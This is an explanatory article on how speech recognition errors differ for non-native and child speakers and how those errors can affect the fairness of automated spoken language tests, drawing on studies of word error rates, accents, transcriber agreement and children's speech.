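# Speech recognition errors on non-native and child speakers, and what they do to automated language tests

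## How a computer marks a spoken language test

In an automated spoken language test, a person speaks into a microphone and software marks the answers. Most of these tests measure a second language (L2), meaning one learned after the speaker's first language (L1), and the second language is usually English. Universities use the results to admit foreign students, immigration authorities to decide on visas, employers to hire, and schools to check how well pupils are learning the language. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) also lists the allocation of public funds among the decisions based on automated scores.

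The main argument for automated marking is that there may be too many learners for human examiners to test. In *Impact of ASR Performance on Free Speaking Language Assessment*, Knill, Gales and colleagues (2018) cited a forecast of more than 1.5 billion learners of English by 2020 and thought it would be very difficult to train enough examiners for them.

Tests often report results as a level on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), whose six levels, from lowest to highest, are A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. A speaker at A1 has minimal command of the language, a speaker at B1 has limited but effective command, and a speaker at C2 has full command. Some tests add half levels and give each level a number, so B1 might be worth 3 points, B1+ 3.5 points and B2 4 points.

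### From the microphone to the mark

Speak & Improve, a free practice website that the University of Cambridge runs with partners, uses that scale. *Speak & Improve Corpus 2025* (Knill, Nicholls and colleagues, 2024) describes its test. The learner answers eight questions about themselves, reads eight sentences aloud, gives an opinion for one minute, explains a diagram for another minute, and then answers five questions on a single topic.

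These tasks place very different demands on the recogniser, the automatic speech recognition (ASR) software that turns the recording into text. When a learner reads aloud, the software already has the text, so it only has to match it to the sound (forced alignment) and find where the reader departed from it. A short constrained answer, such as a pupil's reply to "how old are you?", can vary, but mostly within a small set of words that the test's designers can predict. In free speaking, the recogniser has no text to start from and must handle whatever words and grammar the learner uses, as well as false starts.

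Suppose that a learner reaches the opinion task and says, "I am sti- still care about, um, the the environment." (Knill and colleagues use this sentence to explain their transcripts.) The first thing that can go wrong is the recording. *Automatic assessment of spoken language proficiency of non-native children* (Gretter, Matassoni and colleagues, 2019) used tests that Italian pupils aged 9 to 16 took at school. The microphone stayed open for a fixed time and picked up classmates, whispering and jokes. Adults who take tests at home have recording problems too. For *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018), human raters went through 6,000 answers to an English practice test and judged about one in ten impossible to score. Failed recordings accounted for 7% of all answers and silence for another 3%.

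If the recording is usable, the recogniser converts it into a string of words, each with a start and end time. It usually also gives each word a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the word is to be right.

Next, the system computes features, the numbers on which the mark will depend. The basic set in the 2018 study by Knill and colleagues had 33 features of sound and fluency, including speaking rate, the average length of a word, the share of hesitations and repetitions, and the loudness of the voice. Loudness comes directly from the audio. Speaking rate comes from the timed transcript, but many wrong words have little effect on it, because each still counts as one word. Gretter and colleagues relied much more on the text. They drew 111 features from each transcript, including the number of Italian words and the number of content words that also appeared in the best answers to the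 same question, and a single misrecognised noun can change such a count.

The grader then turns the features into a score. Its developers fit this statistical model to answers that human examiners have marked, so at best it reproduces the examiners' judgements, including any slant in them. The Italian grader awarded 0, 1 or 2 on each of six qualities, from relevance and grammar to pronunciation and fluency. The Cambridge grader of 2018 predicted one overall mark and estimated its own uncertainty. Its developers fitted it to the recogniser's flawed transcripts rather than clean human ones, so that its training included the kinds of errors it would meet in a real test. Kwako and colleagues instead trained BERT, a language model, to predict the score directly from the words of the transcript, without hand-made features.

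Filters between these steps take out answers the system is likely to mark badly. Yoon and colleagues place them after the recording, to check whether it contains speech; after the features, to check whether the recogniser or another component failed; and after the score, to check whether it is too uncertain. Depending on the test, a flagged answer may get a mark with a warning, get no mark, or go to a human rater. Yoon and colleagues also distinguish hybrid scoring, where the machine marks most answers and people mark a subset for quality control, from co-grading, where both mark most answers.

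They also measured how well one such filter worked. Their employer, the American testing organisation ETS, had a speech-marking system called SpeechRater, and they added a rule to its filter to catch answers whose transcripts were probably very poor. Of 1,775 answers that human raters considered scorable, the extended filter flagged 77. The automatic marks for those 77 were less accurate, differing from the human marks by an average of 0.83 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 points for the rest. But this was a practice test with no examiner to mark the flagged answers, so about 4% of scorable answers would have received no score. For tests with more at stake, IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* reports that many experts want low-confidence answers to go to human examiners, and that guidelines from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, rule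 out using AI alone to decide a result.

### Counting the recogniser's errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording, and a program lines up this reference transcript with the recogniser's output, looking for the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. The changes are of three kinds: substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where there is an extra word. With N for the number of words in the reference transcript,

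WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

The learner's sentence, without its hesitation, false start and repetition, is the seven words "I am still care about the environment". The recogniser might output "I still cared about the new environment".

| Reference | I | am | still | care | about | the | – | environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | I | – | still | cared | about | the | new | environment |
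| Error | | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | |

Three errors against seven reference words give a WER of 42.9%. The invented output is also correct English, unlike the learner's sentence.

The WER depends on what the reference contains. If the transcriber keeps "sti-", "um" and the second "the", the reference has ten words. The program now finds three deletions and two substitutions (it pairs "new" with the spare "the"), so the WER is 50%, even though the recording and the output are the same. To keep harmless differences from counting as errors, researchers normalise both texts before scoring, for instance by removing fillers and writing contractions in one way. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 utterances on which the recogniser Whisper and the human transcript differed. Whisper's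 version was still fairly accurate in 66 of them. Some merely had "going to" where the transcriber had typed "gonna".

A WER can also go above 100%, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference, and a recogniser can add any number of extra words. If a learner answers "Paris" and the recogniser outputs "pair is", it has made one substitution and one insertion against a one-word reference, so the WER is 200%.

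Word error rate also gives every error the same weight. Missing an "um" counts as much as missing a "not", though, as *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out, only the second is likely to change the meaning. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that researchers broadly agree that giving important words more weight would be better, but have not found a weighting that suits every use.

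### How far people agree on what a learner said

All of this assumes that the reference transcript is correct, but human transcribers often disagree about L2 speech. The figure that most authors repeat comes from Zechner (2009), *What Did They Actually Say?*, which studied spontaneous answers in an English proficiency test and found that transcribers disagreed on 15 to 20% of words, measured as WER. Evanini, Higgins and Zechner (2010), in *Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Transcription of Non-Native Speech*, found much the same. On spontaneous answers, an expert's transcripts differed by 18.3% from a gold standard that two other experts had produced in turn. On answers read aloud, where the transcriber could see the text, the difference was 4.7% in one batch and 8.1% in another. Each batch held only ten recordings, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two tasks is large.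 For native speech, they note, experts usually agree on more than 95% of words.

Children's test answers seem even harder to transcribe. Pairs of transcribers agreed on only 75 to 78% of the words in the Italian pupils' English answers, and 82 to 83% in their German answers. The transcribers were high-school students and not native speakers of either language, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

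A recogniser with a WER of around 20% on spontaneous L2 speech may therefore differ from the reference transcript about as much as a second human transcriber would. Kwako and colleagues made this comparison for 100 answers from children in grades 2 and 3, and called their WER of 22.3% close to human parity. The comparison is loose because the children's answers typically lasted under five seconds, while Zechner's transcribers worked on spontaneous answers in a proficiency test. A recogniser and a human can also make different mistakes at the same WER.

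Evanini and colleagues attribute the disagreement between transcribers to disfluency, grammatical errors and mispronunciation, all of which are more common among weaker speakers. If they are right, the reference transcript is least reliable for the speakers on whom recognisers do worst, and part of a measured difference between groups may come from the transcribers.

The way projects make their transcripts also distorts measured recognition accuracy. To save time, the Speak & Improve annotators corrected a recogniser's output instead of transcribing from scratch, and a tired annotator can easily miss a wrong word that seems plausible. They tagged words they could not make out, and the organisers of a research competition based on the recordings excluded phrases containing those words from the recogniser scoring. This is reasonable because nobody knows the right answer, but it removes some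 of the hardest speech from the evaluation. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, checked the practice of correcting automatic transcripts on online Spanish classes for English speakers. Their corrected captions agreed with transcripts made from the sound alone on 91.98% of words. The check covered less than six minutes of audio, which is enough to rule out a gross problem but not to show whether agreement was equally good for learners and teachers.

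### Worse recognition and unfair marks

Discussions of these tests often confuse error-rate gaps with score bias. An error-rate gap means that the recogniser makes more errors on one group of speakers than on another. Score bias means that speakers of equal ability receive different scores depending on their group. Kwako and colleagues connect the two cautiously, writing that less accurate transcripts "could lead to biased scores".

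Kellert and colleagues tried six recognisers on speech from the Spanish classes, with no marking involved. All six had higher error rates for learners than for instructors. The most accurate had a WER of 12.8% for instructors and 22.9% for learners. Its overall WER, 15.6%, is closer to the instructors' rate because they produced 72% of the words.

Whether a gap of that sort would reach a score depends on the grader. Imagine two groups of candidates with different first languages, all of whom human examiners have placed at B1, worth 3 points. The recogniser's WER is 15% for the first group and 30% for the second. Nearly all the extra errors are substitutions, with the wrong word in the right place, and the grader uses only speaking rate and the length of pauses. Those numbers barely move, and both groups average 3 points. The error-rate gap is large and there is no score bias. (The second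 group would still be badly served if the test also sent them feedback on their vocabulary.)

Now suppose the WER is 20% for both groups, but people in the second group tend to pause longer between clauses, a habit from their first language that examiners do not penalise. The grader deducts marks for long pauses because its training recordings came mostly from the first group, in which long pauses went with weak English. The first group averages 3 points and the second 2.5. The scores are biased even though the error rates are equal, and a perfect recogniser would not remove the bias.

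Speakers' ability affects how accurately a computer recognises their speech. With the better of the two recognisers that Knill and colleagues tested in 2018, the word error rate fell from 43.7% for speakers at A1 to 25.1% at B1 and 21.2% at C1 and C2 combined. A group made up largely of beginners will therefore have high error rates and low scores even if the marking is fair. To find bias, researchers have to compare speakers of the same ability. When they do this for a single test question, the difference that remains between groups is called differential item functioning (DIF). The measure of ability must not come from the automatic score being examined, so researchers usually use human marks or the candidate's results on the rest of the test.

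## Recognition errors on accented adult speech

In nearly every comparison, speech recognisers make more errors on non-native English speakers than on native ones. The gap varies widely between sets of recordings, and part of the measured difference has nothing to do with accent. For a language test, the cause of an error matters as much as the number of errors. An error is some evidence about the speaker's English if people also struggle to understand the word, but otherwise it is evidence only about the recogniser.

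### How an accent turns into wrong words

A recogniser learns from transcribed recordings which sounds go with which words, and it is most accurate on pronunciations close to those in the recordings. Adults who learn English usually carry over sounds from their first language. Many Hindi speakers, for example, pronounce the "t" at the start of an English word without the small puff of air that Americans give it, or with the tongue curled back. A recogniser trained mainly on American speech will often transcribe this "t" as a "d".

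O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, traced such errors sound by sound. They tested a version of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0, trained to transcribe on 100 hours of audiobooks, on sentences read aloud by 24 speakers of six first languages. It has no separate component for judging which words are likely, so its spelling stays close to the sounds. In one sentence read by a Mandarin speaker, it transcribed "simple" as "simbol", "his" as "ease", and a short extra vowel before "no" as "a". For one Hindi speaker, the most common confusion was "d" for "t".

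They also counted how often each expected sound turned into every other sound for each speaker. A clustering program given only these counts tended to group speakers with the same L1. So the errors are systematic, and a longer test will not average them out.

Rhythm and stress also cause recognition errors. English speakers stretch stressed syllables and shorten the rest, sometimes until the vowel almost disappears. Speakers of languages with more even syllables often give every vowel its full length. They may pronounce "comfortable" with four clear syllables, which a recognizer might transcribe as "come for table". Stress on the wrong syllable can turn "desert" into "dessert".

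Most current recognisers also take into account how likely each sequence of words is. This often helps accented speakers, because "simbol" is not an English word and "simple" fits the sentence. But when the sound is ambiguous and the learner's phrasing is unusual, the most probable sentence may not be the one the learner said. Recognisers that handle many languages may also have to identify the language first, and they can get it wrong. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) found that when software misidentifies non-native English, its wrong guesses cluster around the speaker's L1 and related languages. A testing company can avoid this problem by fixing the language setting to English.

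Recognisers do not learn from enough accented speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines the recordings that developers use to train and check their systems. VoxPopuli, one of the more varied collections, has 29 hours of accented English out of 1,800 hours. In Common Voice, a large collection of recordings from volunteers, mainstream American is by far the most common English accent. Developers of the recognisers the paper covers had reported 61 evaluations on English recordings, only 12 of which took any account of accent diversity. A developer can therefore release a model that has become worse on some accents without noticing. This seems to have happened with MMS, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one set of sentences read with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its WER was 65 percentage points higher than that of the Whisper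 model before it in the paper's series of models.

Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, examined how four recognisers represent speech internally. A recogniser processes a recording through many layers of calculation. In all four, recordings of non-native speakers stayed separate from those of native speakers even in the deeper layers, which could in principle have discarded the accent and kept the words. The further the speaker's first language was from English, the greater the separation tended to be.

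### How large the gap is

Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten recognisers on seven collections of English speech. The recognisers were six versions of OpenAI's Whisper, three models from NVIDIA's Canary family, and Microsoft's Phi-4, a general language model that also accepts sound. Their most useful comparison comes from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same 69-word passage, so wording cannot affect the result. The WER ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% for native readers and from 3.7% to 11.9% for non-native readers.

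| Recogniser | Native WER (%) | Non-native WER (%) | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper-base | 2.5 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Whisper-small | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Whisper-medium | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Whisper-large | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Learners' answers in real tests are much harder to recognise than this passage. The ten recognisers had WERs of 12.8% to 24.0% on the Speak & Improve recordings and 13.9% to 38.8% on a private Cambridge collection of formal assessments. Neither collection includes native speakers doing the same tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from accent and how much from speaking without a script.

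Error rates fall in between on L2-ARCTIC, the collection of read sentences that O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen used, which has four speakers for each of Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. The four recognisers that Roll and Graham ran on it had a WER between 6.8% and 8.9%. In a 2025 comparison of five recognisers on 2,400 of the sentences, Whisper and the commercial service AssemblyAI did best, with match error rates of 5.4% and 5.6%. Match error rate divides the errors by the number of correct words plus errors, so it comes out slightly lower than WER. On unscripted stories from 22 of the speakers, the differences between first languages were not statistically significant, but with fewer than four speakers per language on average, only a very large difference would have reached significance.

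Larger collections do show differences by L1. Roll and Graham grouped speakers by how their first language uses pitch and stress. Canary-1B's WER was about 10% for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, in which pitch distinguishes words, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages that rely on stress. Roll and Graham suggest that pitch and rhythm carried over from the L1 may be responsible, but their grouping cannot separate the effect of tone from that of other features the tonal languages share, such as tight limits on which consonants can end a word. Metzger and colleagues' results also suggest that tone is not the whole explanation. Vietnamese was the hardest accent in two of their eight datasets and Cantonese in another, but Korean, which has no tones in its standard form, was the hardest in two more.

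Cheng and colleagues used a broader measure, a score for a language's overall distance from English. Errors rose with distance in five of six collections. When they pooled the collections, Whisper-small made about 50% more errors on speakers of the most distant languages than on speakers of the closest. But distance predicts errors only loosely. In single collections, it accounted for 1% to 56% of the variation in errors between first languages.

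Native speakers with unfamiliar accents can have the same problem. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognisers on customer-service conversations in fourteen English accents. Scottish English was among the hardest, along with Singaporean, Chinese and Indian English, while general American and Australian were among the easiest. For several recognisers, the easiest and hardest accents were more than 10 points apart.

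### Whether better recognisers widen the gap

Roll and Graham's best-known claim is that progress makes the inequality worse. They calculated a relative gap for each recogniser,

relative gap = (L2 WER − L1 WER) / L1 WER

and found that it rose from 243.6% for Whisper-tiny to 504.0% for Whisper-medium. They call this conformation bias, and the idea has spread beyond speech research. Choi and Dela Cruz (2025), in *Designing AI to Understand Every Student*, an article for educators, repeat it as a reason to collect more recordings of learners.

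In the table above, the ratio of non-native to native error rates rises from 3.3 with Whisper-tiny to 4.6 with Whisper-medium, while the difference between them falls from 8.3 percentage points to 3.6. On the 69-word passage, Whisper-tiny gets about two or three words wrong for a native reader and eight for a non-native reader. Whisper-medium gets fewer than one wrong for the native reader and about three for the non-native reader. The ratio rises even though the better model removes more errors for the non-native reader, because the native error rate is now so close to zero that almost any remaining difference produces a large ratio.

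Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* when they compared Black and white American speakers. An older recogniser had a WER of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers, a relative gap of 58%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a 2026 model from China, had WERs of 8.5% and 2.8%, a relative gap of 203%. The newer model was more accurate for both groups, even though the relative gap was larger. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the relative gap.

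The percentage-point difference in WER is a better guide to the effect on test scores than the relative gap. If a new recogniser halves the WER for both groups, the relative gap stays the same, but half as many wrong words can affect each learner's mark. The relative gap is more useful for judging whether developers' work benefits everyone equally.

Roll and Graham's percentages also mix the effect of accent with the effect of speaking style. Simple averages of the error rates in their paper come close to the published 243.6% and 504.0%, which shows what data went into the Whisper comparison. The native speakers read set texts, while the non-native data also includes two sets of learners' test answers, and many of those from Speak & Improve are unscripted. A recogniser that became nearly perfect on read speech but improved less on spontaneous speech would show a widening relative gap even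 if accent made no difference.

Roll and Graham also did not run Whisper on Common Voice, L2-ARCTIC or ALLSSTAR (a collection of speech from an academic setting), so its averages cover different recordings from those for Canary and Phi-4. Phi-4, the newest of the ten recognisers, had the largest gap, but ALLSSTAR probably accounts for much of that. Its WER there was 24.8%, compared with 9.3% to 10.7% for the Canary models. On Common Voice, one of the few collections with both native and non-native speakers, most recognisers did almost equally well on the two groups. Roll and Graham think the mixed quality of volunteers' recordings may hide the usual difference.

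Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gap closes by itself as recognisers improve. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and measured the gap in WER, in percentage points, between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented readings of *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, L2-ARCTIC and a set of recordings from the British Isles. On L2-ARCTIC, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a 10-point gap. On the British Isles recordings, the gap widened again with the last few releases.

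This is a demanding test because it tracks the accent recognised worst in each dataset. With only 16 recognisers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a slow decline. The 16 also come from eight organisations with different aims, and a model that Meta built to cover many languages is not really a successor to one that OpenAI built for accuracy. But a testing company chooses from much the same list, and the results give it good reason not to assume that the newest release will be more equally accurate across its candidates' accents than the last.

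Some of the newest models have a smaller gap between accents. On Common Voice recordings, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-small had a word error rate (WER) of 11.5% for American accents and 17.6% for Indian accents, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had WERs of 5.8% and 7.8%. The gap fell from 6.1 percentage points to 2.0 and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.3, so a more accurate recogniser does not necessarily have a larger relative gap. However, the recordings were short, scripted sentences, and many people with an Indian accent have spoken English since childhood.

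Whisper-large-v3, by contrast, had a WER of 7.5% for American accents and 19.0% for Indian accents. About half of its errors on the Indian accents were added words, many of them from phrases it repeated over and over. A few such recordings can raise the WER of a whole group, and the 95% confidence interval for the Indian figure runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. The data therefore cannot show whether Whisper-large-v3 is worse for Indian speakers than Whisper-small. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, which also tested Qwen3-ASR models, found no simple link between a model's accuracy and how evenly it performs across accents. NVIDIA's Parakeet V3 was more accurate on average than Canary-1B (a WER of 9.2% against 11.2%) but had a larger relative difference between accents (48% against 26%).

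### Speakers and recordings that distort the comparison

Speech recognition makes more errors on some speakers than on others with the same background. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, studied thirteen men with non-standard British accents. Accuracy varied among them, and hesitations and imprecise articulation partly explained which men were recognised least accurately. In a small group, one or two speakers who are hard to recognise can create an apparent accuracy gap with other groups.

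Recording more sentences from each person does not solve this, because the sentences share the speaker's habits. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a statistical model that takes this into account, a mixed-effects Poisson regression. For each recording it assumes

log(expected errors) = log(words in the reference) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other known factors

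The group effect is the gap the researcher wants to measure. The speaker effect accounts for differences in how easily speakers within a group are recognised. The last term can include age, sentence type or any other recorded variable.

Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with no real difference between them. Each had 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings, and speakers varied quite strongly. A sound method should produce a statistically significant gap in about 5% of such simulations. The usual method, which treats every recording as independent, produced one in 42.6%, while their model produced one in 5.2%.

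They also showed the effect on real audiobook recordings. Men had a significantly lower WER than women under the usual method in one standard test set, with 40 readers, and a significantly higher one in another, with 33. Neither difference was significant once the model allowed for differences between speakers.

Many accent studies have fewer speakers than this. L2-ARCTIC has four speakers for each first language, so any ranking of first languages based on it depends heavily on who those four people are. Ginjala and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling recordings rather than speakers. Cheng and colleagues' pooled model accounts for differences between collections but not between speakers. Both sets of results may well be right, but they are less certain than the published statistics suggest.

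Differences between the groups other than accent can distort the comparison even more. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, an unrelated factor raised the number of errors by about 11% and was present in 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. In 83.3% of the simulations, the usual method reported a gap that did not exist. In a language test, the factor could be a cheap headset or a noisy room that is more common in one country than in another.

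WER for Nepali speakers of English can vary greatly between sets of recordings. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of about 38% for Whisper Large on its 57 speakers, compared with 2 to 3% on audiobook recordings. Ginjala and colleagues ran Whisper-large-v3 on Fair-Speech, a dataset Meta recorded in the United States, and found a WER of 1.7% for speakers whose L1 was Nepali. The speakers, texts and equipment all differed, so their shared accent cannot explain why the first group's WER was more than twenty times the second's.

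The usual gap is reversed in the Fair-Speech recordings, where Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the native group including many of the Black and Native American speakers, for whom recognisers made more errors. Cheng and colleagues found the same reversal and asked four people to tell native from non-native speakers in these recordings by ear. The listeners were right 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of the non-native speakers may have had little audible accent.

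Background noise can create a false gap in error rates between accents or widen a real one. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise to the Common Voice recordings, the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but only from 5.8% to 7.4% for American accents. Evaluating a recognizer on clean recordings may therefore underestimate the gap among candidates who take a test at home.

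The effects of proficiency are also likely to be confused with those of accent. Graham and Roll's earlier study, *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper's error rate, like the Cambridge recogniser's, was linked to speakers' English proficiency as well as their L1. Many errors on learners' speech come from hesitation rather than accent. *LearnerVoice* (2024) classified 4,139 errors that a small Whisper model made on learners' spontaneous speech. Filler words such as "um" were involved in 37.6% of them, and self-corrections in 17.1%. If a study compares learners' spontaneous speech with native speakers reading aloud, many of these errors will look like effects of accent.

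### Whether people find the same speech hard

Researchers who study foreign accents distinguish three things. Intelligibility is how much of the speech a listener understands, comprehensibility is how easy the listener finds it to understand, and accentedness is how different it sounds from native speech. Speech with a strong accent can be perfectly intelligible. A test of whether someone can communicate should therefore penalise a lack of intelligibility, but not an accent as such.

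Issa and colleagues (2026) compared Whisper large-v3 with ten human listeners on non-native Arabic speech. Whisper had a WER of 66%, and the listeners averaged 67%. Whisper made fewer errors on speech rated more intelligible, so its errors partly reflected how well people could understand the speaker. But it also made more errors on speech that listeners rated as more accented, and comprehensibility ratings did not reliably predict its errors. The study was exploratory and used Arabic recordings in which listeners missed about two words in three, so it is weak evidence about learners of English whom most listeners can follow.

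*Accented sentence and word recognition* compared how 75 people and several sizes of Whisper transcribed 300 English sentences, half spoken with an American accent and half with a Mexican Spanish accent. Larger models made fewer errors on the final word of each sentence, but errors remained more frequent for the Spanish accent. When the final words were cut out and played alone, people recognised them better than Whisper did, which suggests that a one-word test answer may be harder for a recogniser than for an examiner.

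The rest of the sentence helped people recognize the last word only when it made that word easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows". It helped Whisper somewhat even when the ending was odd, such as "the nose".

Changes in speech rate also affected Whisper's error rate and human understanding differently in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026). This matters for learners, who often speak slowly. The paper advises caution about using a recogniser in place of human listeners to judge artificial speech, and the same caution seems reasonable for learners' speech.

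O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen provide the most detailed comparison, because trained annotators had already marked which sounds the L2-ARCTIC speakers replaced with others. For most sounds that went wrong, the recogniser and the annotators agreed on the most common replacement but often disagreed on how frequently it happened. Annotators accepted only 39.7% of the Spanish speakers' "th" sounds, but the recogniser's output had the right sound in 74.1% of cases. Annotators accepted 95% of the Hindi speakers' attempts at the vowel in "boy", while the recogniser got only 57.5% right. This vowel is rare in English, so the second comparison probably involves few words.

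These annotators knew the intended sentence and were judging pronunciation, so their marks do not show whether a listener would have understood the word. Still, the errors on the Hindi vowel clearly reflect the recogniser more than the speaker, and the Spanish "th" shows that a correct transcript can hide a pronunciation that annotators would mark as wrong. A developer who wants to treat recognition errors as a sign of poor English would need to check them against human listeners separately for each L1, because errors that track listeners' judgements across all candidates may not do so for speakers of one language.

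## Recognition errors on children's speech

Speech recognisers make many errors on very young children's speech, even when the children are speaking their first language. The error rate drops quickly with age, and training on children's speech lowers it further. Many children who take automated language tests are speaking a second language. In the best available comparison, which is Dutch, a foreign accent raises the error rate more than being a child does. It is unclear how the two effects combine.

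### How a child's speech misleads a recogniser

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of a child's body. The throat and mouth form a tube, the vocal tract, which strengthens some frequencies of the voice. These resonances are what distinguish one vowel from another. With the tongue in a neutral position, the vocal tract behaves roughly like a pipe closed at one end, which resonates at the frequencies

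Fₙ = (2n − 1) × c / 4L

where n is 1 for the lowest resonance, 2 for the next and so on, c is the speed of sound, and L is the length of the tube. If c is 350 metres per second, a man's vocal tract of 17.5 cm has its first two resonances near 500 and 1,500 hertz. A young child's, at 12 cm, has them near 730 and 2,190 hertz. Those frequencies lie about halfway between a woman's vowels in "bed" and "bad", so a recogniser trained only on adults may take the child's neutral "uh" for one of them.

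A child's higher pitch also makes the resonances harder to locate. In a vowel, almost all of the voice's energy is at multiples of its pitch. If a man speaks at 100 hertz, the multiples at 700 and 800 hertz are close enough together to show a resonance at 730 hertz clearly. If a child speaks at 300 hertz, the nearest multiples are 600 and 900 hertz, and a resonance between them may hardly show.

Children's timing is less stable too. *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* (Feng, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) lists a slower and more variable speaking rate among the reasons children are hard to recognise. English speakers hold a vowel longer before "b" than before "p", so a child who stretches the vowel in "cap" may seem to say "cab". A pause in the middle of a long word can make it look like two short ones.

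Young children are also still learning some sounds and sound sequences. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, by DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, gives the examples "nana" for banana, "tup" for cup, "ephelant" for elephant and "pasketti" for spaghetti. A recogniser that takes account of likely words may still get "elephant" right, because no other English word is close. But it may get "cup" or "banana" wrong, because "tup" is also close to "tub" and "top", and "nana" is itself a word.

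Context helps a recogniser identify a child's words less than an adult's, because the child's grammar is still developing. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz) quotes a child who said "there was a elephant and a cow". Few adults would say "a elephant", so a recogniser trained on adult sentences may output "an elephant" or a different noun.

These differences would matter less if developers trained recognisers on more children's speech. OpenAI trained Whisper-large-v2 on 680,000 hours of speech. DrivenData assembled about 515 hours for its competition on children's speech, an amount Flasterstein and colleagues call large for the field. Some of the company's other recordings were too sensitive to share with participants.

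Mispronounced sounds may explain only some of the recognition errors on children's speech. Feng and colleagues listed the five sounds that Dutch recognisers got wrong most often in each age group, and the lists for children, teenagers and older adults shared many sounds. They concluded that differences in pitch, speaking rate or choice of words probably matter as well. However, ranking the worst sounds is a crude test, because the lists for children and teenagers would be the same if children pronounced every sound a little less clearly.

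### Error rates by age

In June 2025, DrivenData tested Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on children's speech, on three collections of preschool recordings. Word error rates for children under six were between 40% and 76%. On a public leaderboard, leading recognisers had word error rates of 6 to 7% on adult speech. The adults and children were saying different things in different conditions, so age doesn't account for the whole difference.

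Running one recogniser on children of all ages shows the effect of age more clearly. Li (2026) did this with a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet that had no extra training on children's speech, and *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* reports a WER of 58.2% at ages 3 to 4 and 14.7% at ages 8 to 11. Older studies collected in The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* show a similar decline, with WERs of about 35% at ages 4 to 6 and between 11% and 13% for children over 10.

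From January to April 2026, DrivenData held a competition to find models that recognize children's speech more accurately. The three winners of the main track all fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and the best had a word error rate of 19.4%. DrivenData then used the winning methods to train two models. Pasketti-word, which outputs words, was trained on 372 hours of speech by more than 3,600 children. Pasketti-phonetic, which outputs individual speech sounds, was trained mainly on 116 hours of phonetically transcribed speech. DrivenData tested both on recordings that were not used in training.

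| Age | Parakeet without child training, WER (%) | Pasketti-word, WER (%) | Pasketti-phonetic, wrong sounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58.2 | 31 | 36 |
| 5–7 | 34.2 | 11 | 32 |
| 8–11 | 14.7 | 10 | 21 |
| 12 and over | 41.1 | 5 | 16 |

The Parakeet figures come from Li's own division of the competition data, so only the broad pattern is comparable across columns.

In the competition data, the oldest group's recordings are all single words, recorded to check pronunciation, so the 5% for this group does not show that the model can follow a teenager's conversation. DrivenData describes the recordings as particularly challenging, while Li thinks the task may be simpler than the others. Both may be right, since the model's WER for this group fell from 41.1% to 4.8% after Li trained Parakeet on children's recordings. Isolated words are probably hard for a recogniser used to sentences, but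 easy once it has learned which sort of words are likely.

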